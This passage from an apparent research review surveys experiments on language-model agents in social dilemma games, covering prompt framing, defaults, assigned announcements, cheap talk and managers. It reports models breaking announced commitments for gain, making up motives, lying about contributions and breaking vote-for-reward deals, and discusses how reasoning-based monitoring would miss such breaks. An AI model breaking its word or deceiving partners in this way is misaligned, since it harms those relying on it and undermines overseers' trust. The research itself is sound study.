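Group size had little effect. With 32 players, a contributor gets back less than 0.05 of each token, so they lose more by contributing than they would in a group of four. The models still contributed 54% of their tokens without a story and up to 98% with one. They seem to be responding to a cue more than calculating payoffs.

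Großmann and colleagues then gave each player a text drawn at random from the twelve, and the ranking reversed. When everyone has the same text, a player's expected total over five rounds is 50 tokens plus 25 times the share contributed. Players who all had the most effective story, about an old man and his sons, would therefore earn about 74 tokens each, and players who were all told to maximise their own reward would earn about 62. In the mixed groups, players with that story earned 64 on average, and those told to maximise their own reward earned 91.

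The rules of the game largely explain the reversal. Generous players contribute to a pool that everybody shares, so they do well among themselves and badly among players who keep their tokens. A contract narrative could have the same drawback if it appeared in only one company's prompts, because it might make that company's agent more cooperative and therefore easier to exploit. Cobben and colleagues gave both parties the same kind of addition, which is the favourable case.

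Großmann and colleagues chose their stories informally and did not control for emotional tone. They also point out that anyone who wants a particular strategy from a model could ask for it directly. The stories' vocabulary may matter more than their plots, since a story about teamwork uses many words related to teamwork.

Another experiment found that a narrative had little effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a public goods game as a community project, with "community members" making investments. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.79 of its 20 tokens, compared with 18.71 under the original wording. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed moderately more than before but still far less than Llama. This is weak evidence against an effect of stories, because Llama already contributed nearly all its tokens under the original wording and the narrative version was run only once. The narrative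 also changed the description of the game, whereas the bedtime stories told each player what had shaped its character.

### A number already filled in

In Cobben and colleagues' experiments, the additions that named the model's own action may have worked mainly as instructions. A default is a simpler way to name an action. It is a value already entered for the person or model making the choice, who can change it. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested defaults on seven models, including four from the GPT-5 series, in two single-decision games.

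In the extraction game, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. If they take X tokens in total, the group earns 2.3X − 0.025X² and divides this in proportion to what each player took. The group does best when X is 46, or 11.5 tokens each, and every player then earns about 13.2. But a player who takes more gets a larger share, and the Nash equilibrium is about 18.4 tokens each, where every player earns about 8.5.

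In the threshold game, each of the four players starts with 50 units and contributes between 0 and 30. If the contributions total at least 60, the players keep everything in their private accounts; otherwise, they lose 90 per cent of it. This game is closer to Stag Hunt than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who expects the others to contribute 15 each has good reason to do the same.

The default consisted of a line such as "Your extraction this round: 26" and a sentence explaining it. Montero-Porras and colleagues measured the default's pull, which is how much it raised the probability that a model would choose the default value. If a model would choose 26 with probability 0.05 without the default and 0.75 with it, the pull is 0.70.

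| Sentence after the default | Average pull, extraction game | Average pull, threshold game |
|---|---|---|
| The value is pre-selected, and you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The value has been pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| The value is shown by default, and you should select whatever number you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests the value, and you should choose your preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

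All four sentences leave the model free to choose and the payoffs unchanged, but some models responded very differently to them. With a default of 26, which is too high to suit either the group or a selfish player, Qwen3.5 9B chose 26 with probability 0.27 under the first sentence, 0.90 under the second and zero under the third. The third sentence, which stresses the freedom to choose, weakened cooperative defaults in the extraction game as well as harmful ones.

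Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording of the default mattered more than which model they tested, but their figures only partly support this. In the extraction game, averages range from 0.42 to 0.70 across the four wordings, and from 0.32 to 0.77 across the seven models when each is averaged over all wordings. In the threshold game, the wordings range from 0.15 to 0.43 and the models from 0 to about 0.63. Gemma 4 31B ignored every default in the threshold game but followed most of them in the extraction game. A safer conclusion is that a default's effect can't be predicted from the model or the wording alone.

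The contract experiments lack a control in which the prompt names the cooperative action without any contract, and these results are the closest available substitute. A number given without a reason often changed a model's choice. The effect might be smaller in the minister's story, where the minister has only two options, because defaults influenced choices less when Montero-Porras and colleagues reduced the options from 31 to 3. They also switched off reasoning in the GPT models, which may have made those models easier to sway.

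An experimenter could also test the contract with penalties by ending its prompt with a similar permissive sentence, telling the model to select whichever action it prefers. The fine would still apply, so a model that weighs penalties should make the same choice as before, while a model that treats the contract as an instruction might cooperate much less.

People in an earlier experiment with the extraction game also moved towards defaults in their first round. The cooperative default of 11 lowered the average choice by 1.5 tokens for people and 5.5 for the models, while the selfish default of 23 raised it by 5.4 tokens for people and 3.3 for the models.

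### Similarity scores

The similarity scores in Kundu and colleagues' experiment give a player new information about what the others will do, if the player believes them, whereas stories and defaults do not, at least on the surface. In the prompt, the researchers also told each model that both agents were trying to maximise their own points and that the other agent had the same information. Six of the nine models switched from defecting to cooperating as the score rose. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every score, and its cooperation increased only slowly.

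Some of the models appear to have calculated which choice would earn them more points. Giving each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates turns payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 into 6, 5, 1 and 0. For a player who expects a dissimilar opponent to defect, this lowers the threshold for cooperating from 50 to 20. In tests with larger gains from the other player's cooperation, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B reached almost full cooperation at scores between 10 and 30. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10 leaves the threshold at 50, and made no real difference to the models' choices. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this, since it often referred to maximising their own points and rarely to the total for both players.

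Rephrasing the similarity score affected some models far more than others. Kundu and colleagues replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and adjusted the number to match, so 80 per cent similar became 20 per cent different. Gemini's choices hardly changed, GPT-5.4 mini continued to defect, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma now cooperated only when the difference was exactly zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether. Gemma had seemed to be one of the models that calculated from the payoffs, so even a model that responds sensibly to them under one wording can depend on that wording.

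The prompts also varied where the score came from. In some, it supposedly measured how well the two agents' answers had matched on a known set of questions, such as moral dilemmas or a personality test. In others, it compared random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls, which contain no information about how anyone will play. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at high scores even when the sequences were random. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the random scores as noise, but at a score of 100 DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent.

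If a score based on coin tosses can produce cooperation, a story about a signed contract for an unrelated office lease might too. A rise in cooperation is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood a mechanism, even when the model responds to the score in the expected direction.

### A familiar story with the payoffs reversed

A sharper test of whether a model reads the terms in its prompt is to change them but keep the familiar words. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) did this with the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual version, two cooperators serve one year each, two defectors serve three years each, and a lone defector goes free while the other prisoner serves five. The reversed version swapped the labels, so that two defectors served one year each and a lone cooperator went free.

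A model that chooses "cooperate" in the usual version to help both players should choose "defect" in the reversed one. In the reversed version, "cooperate" is the selfish action and gives a shorter prison sentence in any single round, so choosing it can be reasonable. But a model that chooses "cooperate" in both versions is probably following the label.

Ong used three descriptions of the game. One called it an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, another kept the prisoners but left out the name, and the last had two players choose between X and Y and lose dollars instead of years. The table shows how often each model chose "defect", or Y, first with the usual payoffs and then with the reversed ones. Each percentage comes from about 20 runs.

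| Model | Game named | Prisoners, no name | X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 35% | 5%, then 100% |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 70% | 25%, then 70% |
| Mistral Nemo, reasoning first | 0%, then 0% | 10%, then 15% | 11%, then 75% |
| Mistral Nemo, answer only | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 90% |

When the prompt named the game, neither model reacted to the reversal. GPT-4o adapted in part once the name was removed, while Mistral Nemo adapted only in the abstract version. That version changed the labels, the setting and the currency at once, so the results can't show which of the three had hindered the models.

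Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. When Cobben and colleagues removed their stories and left only the payoffs, most models defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so current models can act on payoffs alone. Ong's test would need to be run on current models to show whether they still do so when a familiar story contradicts the payoffs.

### What the word "contract" may bring with it

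"Contract" is at least as familiar a word as "prisoner", and most of the training texts that use it will describe parties who gain from an agreement and lose by breaking it. A model may therefore respond to the terms contracts usually contain instead of the terms in the prompt. Ong's prompts gave every payoff, and the models still followed the usual pattern. Most contract narratives give no amounts, so a model has even less information to correct its assumptions. Guessing the size of an unstated fine is reasonable, but relying on typical terms becomes a problem when the prompt states unusual ones, such as a penalty for cooperating.

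Ong's method would work here too. One prompt could describe a contract with a fine of 2 points for defecting, and another could mention only a "Rule K" that subtracts 2 points from anyone who chooses Y. The payoffs would be identical, so any difference in cooperation would have to come from the wording. Cobben and colleagues' four styles can't provide this comparison because they all keep the agreement and change only its tone.

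Asking the model to reason before it answers may not solve the problem. With the unnamed prisoner story and reversed payoffs, GPT-4o switched to "defect" in 70 per cent of runs when it answered directly and in 35 per cent when it reasoned first. Its reasoning identified the story as the Prisoner's Dilemma but included the false claim that a lone defector would go free. A model could likewise write about a contract's penalty in detail and still get its size wrong.

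## Promises assigned before a single decision

The two-sided contract in Cobben and colleagues' prompts combines a commitment with a fine, so a model could be responding to either. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a commitment without a fine. They told the model in the prompt that it had publicly announced an action, then let it choose privately what to do. Breaking the announcement carried no penalty beyond its effect on the payoffs, and there was no later round in which anyone could retaliate.

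Each prompt contained the rules and payoffs of one of six games, an instruction to maximise the model's own payout, and a list of what each player had announced. For example, the list might show that the model had announced a catch of 2 fish and that both other players had announced 4. The other players existed only in the prompt. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each faced about 750 such situations in groups of three, four or five players. Shi and colleagues collected five answers from each model to each situation and counted the most common one as its decision.

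| Game | Rules |
|---|---|
| Public goods | The game from the bedtime-story experiment, with 5 tokens per player. The shared pool again grows by half. |
| Diner's Dilemma | The players split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2, and an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | A volunteer gets 0. The others get 1 if at least one player volunteers and −5 if nobody does. |
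| El Farol Bar | Going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half the players go and −5 otherwise. Staying at home pays 0. |
| Fishing | Each player catches up to 5 fish. If the total exceeds 3 per player, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. |
| Weakest Link | Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and gets 3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 2 times their own. |

Only public goods and Diner's Dilemma are social dilemmas in the strict sense. With three diners, ordering the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 2 to their share of the bill, whatever the others order. Yet each diner nets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. In the other four games, the best choice depends on what the other players do, as in Chicken and Stag Hunt.

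### Four ways to break an announcement

Shi and colleagues define the incentive to deviate on the assumption that everybody else does what they announced:

incentive to deviate = best payoff available to the model − payoff from doing what it announced.

Suppose that in a public goods game with three players, the model has announced 4 tokens and the others have announced 3 and 5. If everyone keeps their word, the 12 tokens contributed grow to 18, and the model gets 7: the 1 token it kept plus a share of 6. If the model contributes nothing and the others keep their word, the 8 tokens contributed grow to 12, and it gets 5 + 4 = 9. That is the best it can do, so its incentive to deviate is 2. The other two players lose 2 each, and the group's total falls from 21 to 19. The model could also break its announcement by contributing all 5 tokens, which would give it 6.5, or 0.5 less than keeping its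 word, and give the others 0.5 more each.

These two breaks have opposite effects, so Shi and colleagues sort broken announcements by what happens to the model and to the group.

| | Group better off | Group no better or worse off | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model gains** | Win-win | Win-win | Selfish |
| **Model does not gain** | Altruistic | Sabotaging | Sabotaging |

In the public goods game, contributing less than announced is selfish and contributing more is altruistic. In the fishing example, breaking a promise can be win-win. If the model catches 2 fish as announced and the others catch 4 each, the total is 10, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. If it catches 1 instead, the lake survives, the model gets 1 fish and the others get 4 each.

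"Sabotaging" is sometimes too harsh a label. Suppose a model is the only player to announce that it will volunteer, and then it doesn't. If the others do as they announced, everyone loses 5 points. But the model may have expected another player to volunteer after all, which is reasonable when players often break their announcements.

### How often the models broke them

Averaged over games, models and group sizes, the models broke 56.6 per cent of their announcements, somewhat less than the 66.7 per cent expected from a player who ignored its announcements. The numbers of scenarios imply that each possible announcement came up equally often, so such a player would match its announcement by chance half the time in the games with two options and one time in six in the games with six. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7 per cent of its announcements, the same rate as that player.

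The next table gives the rates by game, averaged from Shi and colleagues' figures for each model and group size.

| Game | Announcements broken | Broken by a player who ignores its own announcement | Does a profitable break hurt the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 51% | 50% | Always |
| Public goods | 55% | 83% | Always |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 37% | 50% | Never |
| El Farol Bar | 67% | 50% | Never |
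| Fishing | 68% | 83% | Never |
| Weakest Link | 61% | 83% | Sometimes, but the most profitable one does not |

(For fishing, the study records a few selfish breaks in groups of four. Its own rules make these impossible, because a catch that collapses the lake pays nothing.)

In Diner's Dilemma, the announcement made no difference on average. A break rate of 50 per cent means that models were equally likely to order the cheap dish whichever dish they had been assigned to announce. In public goods, models kept 45 per cent of their announcements, against 17 per cent expected by chance. If models treated announcements as binding, both games should show an effect. A number in the prompt may instead work like the defaults that Montero-Porras and colleagues tested, which also had less influence when there were fewer options. Replacing "You publicly announced" with "Default contribution" would show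 how much of the effect depends on promising.

In El Farol Bar, the announcement clearly influenced Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model did the opposite of what it had announced in every situation with three or four players. Half of these reversals would have earned it fewer points if the other players had done as they announced.

### Why the overall rate does not measure selfishness

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5 each broke half their announcements in Diner's Dilemma with three players. DeepSeek always cooperated by ordering the cheap dish, so it broke its announcement only when it had announced the expensive one. GPT-5 always defected by ordering the expensive dish. Llama 3.3 70B broke more of its announcements than either, 67 per cent, but cooperated in five of its six situations.

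Across all six games, about 29 per cent of decisions were win-win breaks, 16 per cent were selfish breaks, in which the model gained at the group's expense, 9 per cent were sabotaging and 3 per cent were altruistic. The selfish share isn't a measure of how selfish the models are, because it depends on the choice of games. It would have been much higher in a set made up only of public goods games and Diner's Dilemmas.

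To allow for this, Shi and colleagues calculate exploitation rates. The rate for selfish breaks is the number of selfish breaks divided by the number of situations in which the model could have made one. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes the same experiment, gives the rates for each model.

| Model | All announcements broken | Win-win | Selfish | Altruistic | Sabotaging |
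|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 95% | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 96% | 54% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 91% | 54% | 21% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 67% | 22% | 49% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 68% | 34% | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen3 235B | 57% | 53% | 52% | 25% | 26% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 82% | 44% | 21% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 68% | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29% | 36% | 10% | 28% | 25% |

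On average, models took 72.9 per cent of the win-win opportunities and 38.4 per cent of the selfish ones. Shi and colleagues infer that most models are more willing to take a gain that harms nobody than to profit at the others' expense.

The structure of Weakest Link accounts for much of this gap. If a model has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest effort among the others is 3, keeping its promise earns it −1 points. An effort of 2 earns it 2 points but lowers the group's minimum, so it counts as a selfish opportunity. An effort of 3 earns it 3 points and harms nobody. A model that maximizes only its own points will therefore choose 3, which the exploitation rate counts as passing up a selfish opportunity.

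In Diner's Dilemma and public goods, where every profitable way to break a promise is selfish, the restraint largely disappears. The figures for each game imply that models took about 76 per cent of the selfish opportunities in Diner's Dilemma and 66 per cent in public goods. They took about 69 per cent of the win-win opportunities in each of Volunteer's Dilemma and Weakest Link, and 96 per cent in El Farol Bar. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3 235B took every selfish opportunity in both social dilemmas, even though their overall selfish rates were only 52 to 54 per cent.

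A low break rate can also be mistaken for integrity. Qwen3 30B kept every announcement in the public goods game and at least 94 per cent of its announcements in Weakest Link, where after five out of six announcements it could have earned more by choosing differently, without harming anyone. It may have been repeating the number in the prompt without working out the payoffs. Its answers were also unstable. All five samples agreed in only 22 per cent of situations, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

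The rates for single games are less precise than the overall rates. Each model faced only 24 situations in each two-option game, and only six of these had three players, so one changed decision moves a three-player rate by 17 percentage points. The overall average varied less, staying between 56 and 57 per cent in groups of three, four and five. When Shi and colleagues extended the two-option games to ten players, the rates showed no clear trend.

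### What the models wrote when they broke their word

Shi and colleagues also collected the written reasoning behind 20,428 answers that broke an announcement, and had GPT-5.1 rate each one for awareness. A score of 1 means the announcement does not appear in the reasoning, and 2 means the announcement appears but the departure from it does not. A score of 3 means the reasoning includes a change, but only in neutral words such as "reconsidering". Scores of 4 and 5 are for explicit talk of lying or breaking a promise, and for strategic reasoning, such as noting that nobody can observe the choice.

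About 54 per cent of the traces scored 1 or 2, 30 per cent scored 3, and 16 per cent scored 4 or 5. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is unreflective pursuit of payoffs, not deliberate deception, and that this holds for most of the models. Their counts support the claim about most models less well, because scores of 1 and 2 form a majority for only four of the nine: GPT-5-nano (89 per cent), GPT-5-mini (85), Qwen3 30B (70) and DeepSeek V3.2 (56). The share is 29 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21 per cent for Qwen3 235B. Without the two small GPT-5 models, the overall share drops from 54 to 42 per cent.

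A model may have considered the announcement even if its trace doesn't mention it. The prompt asked for "brief reasoning", and a model that explains in two sentences why 5 fish won't collapse the lake may have no room for anything else. Some providers also filter the reasoning before users see it.

In one published example, Qwen3 30B had supposedly announced a catch of 0 fish. Its reasoning favours honouring this commitment and gives 0 as the best choice, but the recorded action is 5. Either the model's answer contradicted its reasoning or the software misread the answer. If the software often misread answers, some of the 20,428 promises counted as broken were kept.

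Even so, monitoring agents by searching their reasoning for signs of a broken promise would probably miss many cases. Comparing each agent's announcement with its action is simpler and doesn't depend on what the model writes in its reasoning.

In one of the more explicit traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had announced that it would catch 0 fish, caught 5, and then observed that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules". A contract in the prompt describes such a mechanism. Adding a sentence about a fine for breaking an announcement would test whether the lack of enforcement was the model's real reason.

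### A promise the model never made

Shi and colleagues wrote every announcement in this experiment themselves instead of letting the models write their own. They argue that this separates the decision to break a commitment from the decision about what to commit to, and that it gives every model the same opportunities. They add that models which break even assigned commitments would probably break their own.

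Assigning the announcements is a good control, because if models chose their own, their break rates would partly reflect how ambitious those announcements were. For example, a model that announces a contribution of zero and then contributes zero keeps its promise without cooperating.

The evidence is weaker for promises that a model makes itself. Someone who finds a note saying that they promised to help a stranger move house has less reason to turn up than someone who remembers promising. A model's breaking an assigned promise is therefore little evidence that it would break one it had made. The opposite result would have been more informative, because a model that kept assigned promises would have given us some reason to expect it to keep its own.

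Many of the assigned announcements are also hardly promises. In Diner's Dilemma, half of them were for the expensive dish, and a player who announces that dish but orders the cheap one lets nobody down. The prompts use the word "announced" and never "promised". They also present the other players' announcements at the same time as the model's own, so a model that changes its plan may be responding to what the others announced, as in the fishing example.

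Shi concedes that a model might treat promises it wrote itself differently, and suggests that writing an announcement makes its link to the later action more salient. This could make models more faithful or help them plan a deception. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements and found break rates from 0 to 98.6 per cent, depending on the model and the game. That study also used repeated play and newer models, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

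The artificial design is an advantage for studying contract narratives, because a prompt that says "you have signed a binding agreement" also asserts a commitment that the model never made. The model has no memory of earlier conversations, so it can't use them to check whether it made the promise or signed the contract. An agent that works from a summary of its previous sessions is in much the same position, even if the summary is true.

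Models don't seem to dispute what a prompt says they have done. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more", making up a motive for an announcement that the researchers had chosen. A model that accepts an assigned announcement this readily might also accept that it has signed a contract, but it might not keep to that contract. In this case, the model caught 5 fish despite the announcement of 0.

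The results in Diner's Dilemma also complicate the idea that Cobben and colleagues' additions worked because they named an action, since the announcements named one too and had no effect there on average. One explanation may be that a mediator recommends what the model should do, while an announcement only reports what the model said. Another may be that the prompts in the announcement experiment instructed the model to maximise its payout, which in a social dilemma amounts to telling it to defect. A model that follows instructions would do so and treat the announcement as background. Running the same games without that instruction would help separate these explanations.

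Testing whether writing a promise affects how often a model keeps it would require a paired design. One copy of the model would write an announcement and then choose its action in the same conversation. A second copy would start a new conversation, be told that it had made the same announcement, and then choose. Both copies would face the same payoffs and the same announcements from the other players, so a difference in how often they kept the promise would have to come from having written it, or at least from having it in the conversation as their own output.

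## Promises made during repeated play and office tasks

Shi and colleagues gave each model an announcement it had not written and a single decision to make. When models write their own messages and meet the same partners again, breaking a promise can hurt them later. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied such messages in 19,200 games between small open models.

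### A sentence before every round

Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B each played ten-round games against a copy of itself, without knowing when the game would end. In half of the games, both players wrote one short sentence before each choice, and neither saw the other's until both had finished. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift (also called Chicken), Stag Hunt and Harmony, in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff. The researchers assigned payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the order that defines each game, and varied the setting, with players such as rival firms, friends or nations.

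These messages are weaker than promises because the prompt made them non-binding and barred players from disclosing their choice of action. A player that followed the prompt could express goodwill but couldn't promise to cooperate.

| Game | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages | Points per round, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 82% | 2.34, 2.74 |
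| Chicken | 62% | 84% | 2.25, 2.81 |
| Stag Hunt | 71% | 89% | 3.38, 4.37 |
| Harmony | 70% | 90% | 3.40, 4.43 |

Lorè and colleagues were mainly interested in how often a player changed its action from one round to the next. Messages reduced this from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent of rounds on average. The first figure is higher than random play would produce, since a player who cooperates at random with probability p switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. It was this high because many players simply alternated between cooperating and defecting. Without messages, 91.5 per cent of Qwen's players and 83.2 per cent of Granite's switched after every round.

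This makes the rise in cooperation hard to interpret. In Harmony, defecting always loses points, yet Qwen cooperated only half the time without messages and 94 per cent of the time with them. Temptation can't explain why it defected every other round, since it gained nothing by doing so. Lorè and colleagues suggest that it may be avoiding the letter it gave last, though they did not test this. If so, a sentence between letters might be enough to break the pattern. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages raised cooperation by 47 percentage points for Qwen and 27 for Granite, but by only 11 for Gemma and 9 for Falcon, which both alternated much less.

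Cooperation also rose by a similar amount in all four games, although a player who expects its partner to cooperate should have more reason to defect in a single round of Chicken. The similar rise looks like a response to a cue, but over ten rounds a player might also cooperate to keep its partner friendly. Cooperation could also have risen because the cooperative action was always labeled A, or because the games with messages added several paragraphs of instructions to the system prompt.

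In a follow-up, the researchers took recorded games, changed only the latest message, and used the model's own probabilities to calculate how likely two successive choices were to differ. This measures steadiness rather than cooperation. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the likelihood by 12.9 points compared with no message. Filler text about blue skies and green grass lowered it by 7.4 points, but raised it by 8.2 when presented as the partner's message. For Falcon, real messages and plain filler lowered it by about the same amount, and for Gemma and Granite the latest message made hardly any difference. Only Qwen clearly responded to the message's content.

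After the partner had cooperated, a stated intention to maximize one's own score made Gemma's and Granite's choices less steady than a stated intention to seek mutual benefit. The effect reversed after the partner had defected. Messages significantly increased switching in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, all of which involved stories about friends or teammates.

In two of the models, Lorè and colleagues also found the direction in internal activity that separates a message about mutual benefit from a selfish one, and removed it whenever the model chose an action in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Removing it at one late layer of Qwen raised switching from 6 to 70 per cent. They did not remove a random direction for comparison, so other disturbances at that layer might have the same effect.

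### One word, and one liar

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) limited each message to one word. Their main game was a four-player Stag Hunt. Players who hunt stag get 10 points each if all four do so and nothing otherwise, while players who hunt hare always get 3. Hunting stag therefore earns more on average when the probability that all three others hunt stag is above 30 per cent. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to hunt stag, each must be at least 67 per cent likely to do so.

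Four different models (Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3) never hunted stag without messages, but hunted it 96.7 per cent of the time with messages. In cooperative rounds, 73 per cent of the messages were the word "stag". This names the sender's own action, so it is much closer to a promise than the sentences in the previous experiment. Each model's prompt also included an instruction to send a message that would help it coordinate with the others, which may account for some of the gain.

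In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) tested the effect of a lie by replacing one of the same four models with a script that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. Hunting stag could no longer succeed, so the only sensible response after the first round was to hunt hare. The honest models hunted stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round, 43 per cent in the second, and still 38 per cent in the fifth and last.

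Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped hunting stag permanently after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually continued. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 points per round, and Qwen and Llama earned 0.45. In one game, Qwen wrote that a player had hunted hare in every round so far but that "the repeated use of cooperative words might indicate a growing trust", and it hunted stag again. Continuing to hunt stag is easier to justify when the liar hunts hare only half the time, because stag is then still the better choice for a player who thinks each of the two other honest hunters is at least 78 per cent likely to join in. Against this liar, honest models hunted stag 61 per cent of the time.

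El Mir and colleagues also hid some of the messages, with no liar present. When each player saw only its two neighbours' messages and was told so, all four hunted stag in 5 per cent of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the players, all four did so in 100 per cent. They conclude that models cooperate less because they reason about what they can't see, not because they lack information. But the prompts that told players about the hiding also asked "Is it safe to cooperate?", while the other prompts left out the number of players. Even when every player could see every message, group success was 70 per cent with the first kind of prompt and 100 per cent with the second, so the wording accounts for at least part of the difference.

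### Promises about contributions

Talk is less reliable when keeping a promise costs something. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran a public goods game in which four players could pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another player after each round. When the pool grew by 60 per cent, one-word messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of tokens, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128. They attribute the fall to the exploitation and punishment of players who had signalled cooperation. Exploitation only moves tokens between players, so the lower average must come from punishment.

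When the pool quadrupled, messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent. This version is no longer a social dilemma, because a player who contributes a token gets exactly one token back. Ten rounds of full contribution should pay 800 tokens, but the reported earnings average 480, which is what six rounds would pay. Either the games were shorter than described or the players punished each other heavily despite contributing everything.

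*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger version of the game with managers, elections and private messages. Five players each get 20 tokens in each of 20 rounds, and the pool grows by 60 per cent, so each contributed token returns 0.32 tokens to its giver. The researchers count a decision as cooperative if the player contributes anything. The table shows the share of cooperative decisions in groups of identical models without a manager, with the average contribution in brackets. The researchers ran the silent condition twice.

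| Model | Silent, first run | Silent, second run | Public and private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (10.0) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (19.9) |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% (10.0) | 99.5% (10.0) | 100% (10.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% (12.0) | 55.5% (5.6) | 93% (18.5) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% (8.4) | 97% (9.7) | 100% (15.1) |
| Grok 3 | 16% (1.5) | 4.5% (0.4) | 95% (19.0) |
| Qwen Plus | 0% (0.0) | 0% (0.0) | 62% (5.7) |

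The two silent runs differ by 40 points for Gemini and 33 for DeepSeek, so we can have little confidence in smaller differences in this study. The change in Grok is far too large to be noise. Private messages alone worked less well than public ones, and Gemini cooperated in only 31.5 per cent of decisions when messages were private.

Qwen made 143 explicit promises, such as to contribute 15 tokens, and broke about 19 of them (13.3 per cent). A promise counted as broken if the contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or by more than a quarter. Seyedin and colleagues describe Qwen as a liar because no other model came close to that rate. They also write that Qwen promised to contribute in the baseline and then gave nothing, but players couldn't send messages in the baseline, so the broken promises must come from the other experiments. When vaguer statements of intent, which another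 model interpreted, are included, 20 per cent of Qwen's statements were false with both channels open and 34 per cent with public messages alone.

### What a manager added

A manager in this game sees each player's contribution, while the workers see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment, and each token spent takes 3 tokens from the target. The manager has a similar budget for rewards. Seyedin and colleagues report that when groups had a manager and could also send messages, cooperation rose from 16 to 100 per cent for Grok and from 0 to between 56 and 76 per cent for Qwen. Compared with messages alone, adding the manager changed cooperation by +5 points for Grok and by between −6 and +14 points for Qwen.

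Managers from another model family had a larger effect. Four Qwen workers under a Claude, Grok or GPT-4o manager cooperated in 91 to 95 per cent of decisions and contributed between 13 and 19 tokens, compared with fewer than 6 when a group of Qwen players had only messages. None of these managers spent any tokens on punishments or rewards. The workers had only read that a manager could punish them, much as a model under a contract narrative reads about a fine that it never pays. But the manager also contributed and sent messages, and there was no comparison group with one player from another family and no manager. In a mixed group without a manager, four Claude players kept one Qwen player contributing nearly everything for all 20 rounds, so a good example alone can have a large effect. Each of these results comes from only two games.

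The researchers also varied who could see the punishments. When an elected manager's decisions were public, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok made no false statements of intent. When the punished worker learned only that it had lost tokens, 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 per cent of their statements were false, respectively. Qwen's rate stayed at about 21 per cent. These changes are small, and a punished worker could still guess who was responsible, because only the manager could punish.

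Models broke private deals far more often than promises to contribute. Candidates for manager sometimes offered rewards in exchange for votes. When the post had no salary, only Claude and Qwen did this, but when it paid 5 tokens per round, every model except GPT-4o did. Of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward, the parties fulfilled 18 per cent, voters broke 39 per cent and managers broke 33 per cent. A deal fails if either party breaks its promise, which lowers the share fulfilled. Secrecy probably lowers it too, because a manager who cheats one voter in private doesn't lose the trust of the others.

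### Who may cancel a promise

In an office, a promise can fail even when nobody gains from breaking it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated workplace chat. A colleague asks the model to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. The model agrees, in a reply that the researchers wrote and inserted as its own. Somebody may then cancel the request before the condition comes true.

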